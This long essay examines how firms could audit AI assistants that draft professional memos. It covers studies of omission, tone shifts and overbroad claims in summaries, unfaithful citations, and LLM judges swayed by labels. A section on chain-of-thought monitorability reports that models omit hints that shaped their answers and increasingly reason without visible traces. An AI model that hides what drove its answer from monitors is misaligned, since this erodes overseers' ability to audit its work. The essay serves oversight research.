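The first view will be a worse anchor if it rests on very little evidence. The doctors in the trial could read a whole case in a few minutes, but the accountant faces 10,000 documents. Reading 30 of them before committing will give her little basis for a view, while reading 1,000 will take up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

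A busy accountant may also treat the step as a formality. She can enter last year's figure, or look at the memo on a colleague's screen before she fills in stage A. Software can check that she completed the fields in order, but not that she thought about them. Time also affects whether delaying the AI helps. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who got access to a language model only late in an essay task benefited when they had enough time, but under a tight limit the help could come too late.

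Too many steps can put professionals off the tool. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study of three radiology departments. In two of them, the radiologists found reconciling the AI's findings with their own so demanding that they stopped considering its advice. The protocol limits this burden by applying the four stages only to important judgements. The accountant, for example, could give one estimate of whether the company will survive, and none for the hundreds of smaller questions.

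Finally, the protocol guards mainly against trusting AI too much, and some auditors have the opposite problem. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's resistance to an algorithm's advice even though it outperforms human judgement. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), this aversion is often stronger among experts. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors showed it towards advice from AI. Letting auditors provide some of the input affected how much they relied on the advice, but the effect depended on how far they saw events as outside their control. Auditors who already discount the assistant could discount it even more if recording their first opinion gives them another reason to defend it.

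Suppose the search had worked, and the memo opened with the default notice and put the chance of failure at 80%. The accountant distrusts AI, so she moves only from 30% to 40% and signs the same conclusion as before. Her weight of advice is 10 / 50 = 0.2. If the company fails and the firm has kept only her signed conclusion, a reviewer might well blame the assistant for missing the notice. With both of her views and the memo on file, the reviewer would see that the assistant had found it and could ask her why she gave it so little weight.

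## How often do assistants omit or reframe evidence that matters?

These records and tests take time, so before adopting them a firm would want to know how often assistants leave out or reword something important. Checking the sources is probably enough if this is rare or does little harm, but if it is common, someone needs to audit the steps between the documents and the memo.

Studies often treat omission, framing and a change in the reader's decision as one thing. A memo might leave out the risk of losing the company's largest customer, or mention it in a reassuring half-sentence on the last page. In either case, an accountant who reads the memo might still reach the conclusion she would have reached from the whole file.

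Most of the available figures also come from models that their developers have since replaced.

### Facts left out

Models can leave out information even when they make almost no other errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no fabricated or distorted information in 75 answers each, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano gave some in seven. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. Someone who checked every statement in the larger models' answers against the papers would have found nothing wrong. The models also tended to leave out the same information, so comparing their answers would have revealed few of the gaps.

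The UK government has measured omissions by Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials revise the list, and a language model then labels each response with the themes it mentions.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025, *Consult Evaluation*) had expert reviewers correct the labels in the first live test, on Scottish proposals to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged. In the rest, they added a missing theme 1,671 times and removed a wrong one 763 times. A later test at the Department for Work and Pensions also had more additions (19,047) than removals (6,498) (Incubator for AI, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*).

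The Scottish reviewers also labelled 14% of responses "Other", often because a respondent's reason wasn't on the list of themes. The officials later said most of these reasons had been on Consult's first, longer list, so they had been lost when the software shortened it. For about a third of the responses labelled "Other", Consult had recorded that the respondent gave no clear reason.

These corrections made little difference to the ranking of themes, which is what officials mainly use. Most themes moved by about one place or less. On one question, though, the two most common themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. Makinson and colleagues treat this as a minor difference, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer depending on which count was used.

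Rankings suit consultations because officials want to know how many people hold each view, but they would be a poor measure of the accountant's assistant. When the Incubator for AI compared rankings, it excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses. The same cutoff would exclude the bank's default notice, which is mentioned in only one of 10,000 documents.

### Findings made broader

A summary can report a finding but drop the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

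- a claim about a measured group becomes a claim about a whole category;
- a result in the past tense moves into the present tense;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor who read only that sentence wouldn't know that the result covered 26 weeks.

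Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the instructions. For 100 medical abstracts, the number of summaries that introduced a broader claim was:

| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad claim, so a model could add one to at most 80. Llama 3.3 did so for 73 when instructed not to introduce inaccuracies. Across the models, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although it seems to have reduced them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models in the study differed significantly from the original abstracts.

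These rates count changes whether or not they were errors. Replacing "was associated" with "is associated" counted as broadening, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They ran the last tests in March 2025, so the table can't show how current models perform.

A later survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one possible cause. Language models consistently gave higher credibility ratings than laypeople did to scientific claims that don't specify how many people or things they cover. A model that rates such claims as more credible may also be more likely to write them.

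### Changes of tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured whether summaries kept the tone of the original. Software classified each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the tone changed in 26% of summaries. About 10% of summaries also gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the text. A summary like that could omit or play down a warning on the third page of a bank's letter.

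The first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives a breakdown. For GPT-3.5, which summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, the changes were:

| Change of tone | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 11.2% | 3.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.9% | 2.6% |
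| Positive to neutral | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Any change | 24.8% | 16.0% |

Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, which is hard to separate from positive and negative. In one example, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults and decides to return it. The software classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. But the summary correctly reports that the customer will return the tablet, and many people would call the review negative too.

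Instructions didn't reliably help here either. When Llama 3 8B was told to be unbiased and keep the tone of Amazon reviews, the rate of changes went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning rose from 7% to 23%. The study used GPT-3.5 and mostly small open models, so its rates are a weak guide to the assistant an accounting firm would buy today.

*Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. The gap was largest for hotels with about two and a half to three stars and disappeared at five stars. If memos about companies follow the same pattern, they will be more overly positive about weak companies than strong ones, and the accountant most needs a warning about the weak ones.

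Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight, because the software looks for common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. A summary of a company's file could have a similar problem without any fraud. Forty emails might repeat the directors' belief that the bank is supportive, while the bank states its position only once.

### Summaries written for one side

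Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) separated selection from framing more clearly in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*. They had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. Each model summarised each decision four times (with no role, as a judge, and as a lawyer for each side), for a total of 1,600 summaries.

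Other models then listed the facts in each decision, marked them as good, bad or neutral for one side, and checked which ones appeared in each summary. Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer facts than the neutral summaries. Lack of space doesn't explain this, because o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its criminal summaries with no assigned role.

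To measure one-sided selection, the researchers subtracted the share of unfavourable facts included from the share of favourable facts included. For criminal cases, a positive score means that the summary favours the defence. In percentage points, the scores from the two models that did the marking were:

| Summary | Marked by GPT-4o | Marked by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 |
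| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Experts on a Swiss law blog | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the summaries favour facts that suit the assigned role, but by this measure there was very little one-sidedness in the choice of facts. The defence summaries score higher than the prosecution ones, though no higher than the law blog and lower than the summaries with no role.

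Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference when they read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The wording and order of the arguments probably explain much of this gap, since o1 was instructed to start the defence version with the client's best arguments and rebut the other side's. An auditor who only counted the facts would have missed most of the difference these readers noticed.

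A lawyer who asks for a defence summary knows that it will be written from the defence's side. Cho and colleagues are more concerned about assistants that infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without being asked, but they didn't test this behaviour.

### From the summary to the reader's decision

None of these measurements shows that anyone decided differently. Alessa and colleagues did test this, with 70 people who read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, so readers of the summaries were about 62% more likely to say they would buy, not 32%, as the university says.

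But the researchers had deliberately chosen summaries with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. In the first version of the study, no model made that particular change in more than 2.2% of its summaries. If only those summaries affected readers, the increase in purchases across all summaries would be about

2.2% × 32 = 0.7 percentage points.

Milder changes may also influence people, but this experiment can't show how much. Shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study moved towards the verdict in ordinary AI summaries, though that verdict may have been fair. An accountant can also ask to see the documents behind a memo.

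### Comparisons with people

A fair test would also compare the assistant with the person who would otherwise do the work. Experts did better than AI when Peters and Chin-Yee compared their summaries of 100 medical articles. The experts had written theirs for NEJM Journal Watch, which covers new research for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, while the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. The models were two versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include Claude, which had stayed closest to the originals in the other tests. A busy trainee might also summarise less carefully than a Journal Watch specialist.

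AI has done better at searching and sorting. In Redgrave's comparison on the opioid archive, the AI tool found more of the responsive documents than the human team did. The Department for Work and Pensions had 125 people review Consult's labels on 87,738 responses about reforms to disability benefits:

| Comparison | Identical labels | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.82 |
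| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.71 |

The F1 score combines recall (R) with precision (P), which here is the share of Consult's labels that the reviewer accepts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a reviewer finds three themes in a response and Consult finds two of them and no others, then precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, concludes that Consult labels responses at least as well as people do. However, the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own. Two people who separately correct the same draft will usually end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft is mediocre. The table could therefore show the same figures if Consult were worse than a person at labelling.

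The Department for Transport has a similar tool and tested it both ways. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives these results:

| Measure | People worked without seeing the AI's output | People corrected the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the AI found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for labelling responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

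The gap between the two tests suggests that the second kind overstates the tool's performance, but the tests used different consultation questions, so the gap may not be due only to the AI's output swaying its reviewers. On questions where two people had labelled the same responses, CAT generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. CAT also processes every response, whereas people sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation, so a tool that misses a quarter of the themes may still be an improvement on sampling.

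Consult's best result comes from a review of the water industry that drew more than 50,000 responses. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one.

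If "agreed" means that the labels were identical, one can work out a fairer figure. Let t be the share of responses on which all three agreed. Adding Consult's agreement with each group counts those responses twice, so its average agreement with one group is

(83% + t) / 2.

The groups agreed with each other on 55% of responses and disagreed on 45%. Consult agreed with at least one group on 83%, so it must have agreed with both on between 38% (83% − 45%) and 55%. Its average agreement with one group was therefore between about 60% and 69%, which is higher than the agreement between the groups.

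### Who decides which facts mattered

To measure what share of the important facts a memo omits, someone must first list those facts, and the result depends on the list. Suppose two accountants each list ten facts, and six appear on both lists. A memo that contains only the ten facts on the first list omits 0% of the important facts by that list and 40% by the second.

Disagreement on this scale is common. The expert groups in the water review differed on 45% of responses, and the Department for Transport warns that "experts legitimately disagree" about such texts. Cho and colleagues' three annotators agreed moderately on how well summaries covered the key facts, with a score of 0.61 where 1 is perfect agreement. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90, so they may hardly have agreed.

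Scores can also change greatly between rounds of the same evaluation. On responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. It would be hard to tell from these scores whether the tool did the job well.

Researchers often save money by having a model list the facts or judge the summaries, but this may hide the omissions they want to count. GPT-4o compiled the list of facts for much of Cho and colleagues' analysis, so any fact it overlooked in a court decision couldn't count as missing from a summary. This is a serious concern because the cancer study found that models tend to leave out the same information.

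Nearly all accountants would agree that the default notice belongs in the memo, even if they disagreed about half of the other facts. A test limited to facts like this would miss many debatable omissions, but its results would be much easier to trust.

### A test that would settle the matter

An accounting firm could run such a test on old files. It would need about 300, each containing one document that three experienced accountants had separately picked out as decisive. The accountants should choose without knowing which companies failed, since hindsight makes warnings look more obvious. The current assistant and a human colleague would then each write a memo from every file.

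Suppose the assistant's memos left out the decisive document in 15 of the 300 files, or 5% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 8%). If the colleague's memos left it out in 45, the firm would have good reason to use the assistant, but it would still sign some memos that lacked the most important fact in the file.

The firm would also need to know whether the omissions changed anyone's conclusion. It could randomly assign other accountants to read either the assistant's memo or the same memo with the decisive document added. To test framing, it could compare the assistant's wording with a plain version of the same facts. If omissions were rare and the accountants nearly always reached the same conclusions from either memo, checking the sources would be enough for this kind of work. If even 5% of memos lacked the decisive document and most of their readers passed a failing company, the firm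 would need to sample the excluded documents or keep a record of them.

A hospital would have to run its own version, because the fact that decides a doctor's choice may be a limit on a finding rather than a separate document. The hospital could give some doctors the AI's summary of the dulaglutide trial and others the original abstract, then compare how many would prescribe the drug to patients unlike those in the trial.

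## Do an assistant's explanations, citations and reruns show what shaped its answer?

Suppose a firm learns that its assistant leaves out facts that matter, and a reviewer wants to know why it did so in one memo. The memo doesn't mention that the company's largest customer may not renew its contract, although the contract was among the 200 documents the model received. She could read the reasoning the model wrote at the time, follow the memo's citations, or run the assistant again. People who favour full records and people who favour testing both assume that at least one of these will show her how the assistant produced the memo.

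### Reading the model's working

Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and this seems the obvious place to look. But a model produces its trace in the same way as any other text, one token at a time, and nothing forces it to mention everything that affected the answer. Researchers test for gaps by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
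2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

A trace that argues for C on its merits and never mentions the expert has left out the reason for the change. (Some answers would have changed anyway, so a careful researcher also repeats the questions without the hint.)

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes two such experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their working. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested newer models for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that these also seldom mentioned the hints they were given, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

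Some invented figures show how little a reviewer can conclude from a trace that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint changes the model's answer to 80 of 200 questions, and the trace mentions it in 24 of those cases:

| | Trace mentions the hint | Trace doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer | 24 | 56 |
| Hint made no difference | 0 | 120 |

Before reading a trace, the reviewer would put the chance that the hint changed the answer at 40%. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, that chance falls only to 32% (56 / 176). A trace that does mention the hint gives her much better evidence.

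The accountant's request, "Please confirm that the company can keep trading for twelve months", is rather like a hint. Even if the trace discussed the forecasts at length and never mentioned her wording, the reviewer couldn't rule out that the wording had made the memo more optimistic. If the trace included a line such as "the user wants reassurance", the reviewer could test that lead by rerunning the task with a neutral question.

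Traces are worth keeping for leads like this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer traces are generally easier to check. It scores a monitor, the person or system reading the traces, by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. An auditor could score her own reading of traces the same way, because if she blamed the accountant's wording every time, she would catch every case where it mattered but also blame it where it didn't.

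Reasoning traces may be becoming less useful as evidence. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they put in a trace. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training could do more unwritten reasoning, as could models with certain designs. Later training by reward, or on text that other models wrote, could increase control over the trace. Wang, Low and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of what a monitor would miss, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between text prediction and unwritten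 reasoning.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also finds that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, says that in the institute's tests GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed this only with six-minute problems.

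Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful, for example because training had compressed them, and all three improved. But a trace can be informative about the conclusion without revealing everything that led to it. A page of argument about cash flow would let a reader predict the sentence "the company can probably keep trading", even if the accountant's wording had been the deciding factor.

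The firm may not have the trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what vendors made available in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full trace, a model-written summary, or nothing, and it returned nothing by default for its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. A firm that followed the Singapore statement's advice to record reasoning traces might therefore be storing a model's summary of them, which can leave things out as the memo did.

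### Citations that support a claim but didn't produce it

A citation connects a sentence to a document, but it may show only that the document supports the sentence, not that it caused the model to write it. The ContextCite paper draws this distinction, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents says that it is Berlin. The model might take the answer from that document and cite it, or it might produce the answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way.

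Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the document was among those the model retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Checking a cited source tests the second condition but not the third, which is about how the model arrived at the sentence. Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for documents to attach, so their citations can't meet the third condition. A firm could ask its vendor whether the assistant works this way.

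To test the third condition, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, a set of questions. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, typically two to four tokens, into a different document and asked again. If the model cited only what it had used, there would be no reason for it to cite the altered document. But it did so 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the document was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

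The last figure is hard to interpret, because the model was already citing those documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the comparison it lacked, a run with nothing planted. The effect of planting is then

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted).

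Khan and Bhuyan chose some passages because the first answer had cited them for another sentence, so with nothing planted, the model cited these passages 100% of the time. It cited the altered versions somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which is less damning than it looks given that baseline.

Their main test used passages that the first answer hadn't cited. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that sentence into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Across four sets of questions, the results were:

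| Questions | Source of passages | Cited sentences tested | Citations that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 15% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 3% |

On the Wikipedia questions, 145 of 1,123 citations moved, about one in eight. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web questions.

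Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on these questions is unfaithful, but that rate measures how easily matching words can attract a citation. Before the words were planted, the model may have been citing the article it had used, and the planted words then made the citation move. The share of misleading citations in ordinary memos could therefore be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model was told to answer from the passages, so citing the cartoon passage once it contained the words could count as following instructions. They didn't check any cases by hand to see how often this applied.

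Several documents in a company's file may contain the words "overdraft facility until next March", and the memo could cite any of them. For a plain fact like this, it hardly matters which one the model used. Citations are a less reliable guide to what shaped a judgement. Suppose the memo says the bank "remains supportive" and cites the bank's letter, which is polite and extends the overdraft. The letter is consistent with that statement, but the model's confident wording may have come from forty cheerful emails by the directors. An accountant who checked the letter would find nothing wrong and have no reason to look at the emails.

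A provenance graph built from the model's citations would lead a reviewer to the same letter, and the chain of hashes would protect that incorrect link as securely as a correct one.

### Asking the assistant why

The reviewer could ask the assistant why it left out the customer. It would probably give a plausible reason, but it would generate that reason after writing the answer. The model never received the bank's default notice, so if she asked about that omission, any reason it gave without checking the search records would be a guess.

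Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations depend on the evidence they are meant to explain. They used five small open models as judges, a common way to grade other models' work. Each judge compared two summaries of a document, chose the better one and explained its choice. Most of the tests used two paraphrases by the same model, so the summaries were similar in quality. The researchers then changed only the labels. They told the judge that a language model had written one summary and older software the other, swapped these labels, removed them, or added a badge that looked credible but meant nothing.

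The judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time when true labels replaced false ones, although the summaries were identical. Some explanations followed the labels even when the verdict didn't change. This happened in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B, but in 10% or fewer for three of the other models.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the verdict stayed the same. This figure is hard to accept as it stands. The formula they give is

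distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

and unrelated texts usually have a cosine similarity near 0, which makes their distance about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much closer than that. The figure may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define. They give no confidence intervals, and they studied only judgements about summaries.

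Their remedy could be useful in an audit. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. The software locks the notes, and the judge must then score the summaries from them alone. With locked notes, the judges changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time when the true labels appeared. When they were told to consider the same four criteria but no notes were locked, they still changed their verdicts 76% to 82% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from ties, because judges who worked from locked notes called most pairs equal when there were no labels.

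An accounting firm could have its assistant write a note on each of the 200 documents, and the software could then pass only those notes to the step that drafts the conclusion. The reviewer would know, without having to believe any explanation, that the conclusion came from the notes, the instructions or the model's training, because the model had nothing else at that point. If the note on the customer's contract didn't mention renewal, she would know that the risk was lost when the assistant wrote that note.

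### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Running the assistant again may produce a different memo even if the reviewer changes nothing, much as a New York judge got three different answers to one question from Microsoft's Copilot. Part of the variation comes from the random choice of words, which a setting called temperature controls. Models that run on a vendor's servers often still vary at a temperature of zero, even though they should then always choose the most likely token.

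Horace He and colleagues explained why in September 2025, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article for Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, the research blog of an American AI company. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first version, the computer loses the 0.1 when it adds it to such a huge number. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. The main cause of the variation is the changing load on the server, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He and colleagues found that this isn't the main cause. Vendors process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The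 software arranges its sums differently for different batch sizes, which alters the last digits of the probabilities. This is usually harmless, but if "adequate" and "sufficient" are almost equally likely as the next word, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too.

The researchers sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. When they used software that does the sums in the same order however many requests are processed together, all 1,000 texts were identical. Without such software, the accountant's memo could depend slightly on how many other people were using the vendor's servers when it was generated.

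### What has to stay the same

Time causes larger problems. Vendors retire models, and a firm usually can't keep a copy of a model it reaches over the internet. The firm may also add documents to the client's file or rebuild its index with a newer ranking model. Some assistants store notes about each user from earlier conversations. If the assistant had noted in January that the accountant likes short, positive memos, a reviewer using her own account a year later would be running the assistant without that note.

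To repeat the drafting of the memo, the firm would have to freeze all of the following:

| What to freeze | What could differ otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model version, and the software that runs it | The vendor may have replaced or retired the model |
| Standing instructions and settings, such as temperature and length limits | The firm may have changed them |
| The question as the model received it | The assistant may reword it differently |
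| The passages, in their original order | A new search may return others |
| Earlier conversation and stored notes about the user | The notes may have grown, or belong to someone else |
| The date and any web pages the model consulted | The model may treat March's forecasts as out of date |

If she wants to repeat the search as well, she also needs the original index, ranking model and cutoff.

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment is a good template for such a test. They used the same prompt, fixed the five passages for each question, set the model to choose the most likely token, and changed only the planted words. For passages that the first answer hadn't cited, they could therefore tell in advance that the run with nothing planted would show no effect. An auditor who uses a vendor's model can't assume this, because the batches may vary, so she needs repeated runs of the unaltered input as a baseline.

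A firm that expects to need reruns could download and store an open model. Tapwal and colleagues ran all five of their judges from downloaded copies. With a stored model, a temperature of zero and the kind of software that Horace He and colleagues demonstrated, the reviewer might reproduce the original memo word for word. A rerun like this would also be a strong check on the log. If someone had altered the recorded question, or if the log listed 200 documents when the model had received 150, the rerun would probably produce a different text. However, the firm might have to accept a weaker model.

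### Recovering the pattern without the memo

If the assistant chose its words partly at random, the reviewer has almost no chance of getting the original memo again. Suppose it was 600 tokens long and the model gave each token it chose a probability of 90%. The chance of producing exactly the same text in a new run is

0.9⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁸.

She can still find out how often the assistant leaves out the customer without reproducing the same text. She can keep everything in the table fixed, run the assistant 100 times and count the memos that omit the risk. If 30 do, she can estimate that this set-up omits it about 30% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 40%. The original omission was then an ordinary result of using the assistant this way. There may be no further explanation to find, because the same model, given the same documents and question, writes both kinds of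 memo.

If all 100 rerun memos mentioned the customer, the omission rate would probably be below 3%, by the rule of three. The accountant may have been unlucky to get a memo that left the customer out, but the reviewer should suspect that the reruns lacked an input that mattered and look for it. It could be a stored note that the accountant likes positive memos.

None of this works once the vendor has retired the model. A hundred runs of its successor would measure how often the successor omits the customer, which might differ from how often the accountant's model did. For its most important memos, the firm would therefore have to do the runs around the time the accountant signs, before anyone has a reason to question the advice, and keep the results.

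## Can anyone establish how the professional's judgement was formed?

A reviewer can run the assistant a hundred times and count the memos that leave out a risk. The reviewer can't do this with the accountant, who formed her judgement once and now knows how things turned out, but can ask what persuaded her and look at the traces she left as she worked. If someone has run a suitable experiment, the reviewer can also compare her with other accountants.

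### Asking the accountant

If the accountant says that the forecasts persuaded her, she may be sincere and still be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

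Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would. In several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. If the accountant does this too, she may say "the forecasts persuaded me" only because any accountant would expect forecasts to have persuaded her.

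People will even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these rounds, or about 26% counting every sign that they had noticed, including what they said afterwards. Some justified their "choice" with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

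Critics have found weaknesses in both experiments. Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that the shoppers probably compared the stockings from left to right, found no difference and settled on the last pair. Position would then have mattered only because it decided which pair came last, and the shoppers' denials would have been roughly true. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013. People noticed the switch 33% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 80% of the time when an interviewer had first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen.

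The timing of the question matters too. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what is on their minds if they think aloud while they work, but are much less reliable when asked later why they did something. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task. The accountant could therefore record her thoughts as she read the memo. A remark such as "good, the bank is supportive" would be useful evidence, although she couldn't mention an influence she hadn't noticed.

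Experiments with AI also suggest that people have some insight into what influences them. The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study ranked the AI summary and the customer reviews by how helpful they had been. In about two thirds of cases, they ranked the source that had influenced their ratings more as the more helpful one. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced their ratings more, and in about 5% they made the opposite mistake.

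Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. But they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and a source can be influential without being helpful. The shoppers in the study also ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, so most mismatches were likely to be underestimates.

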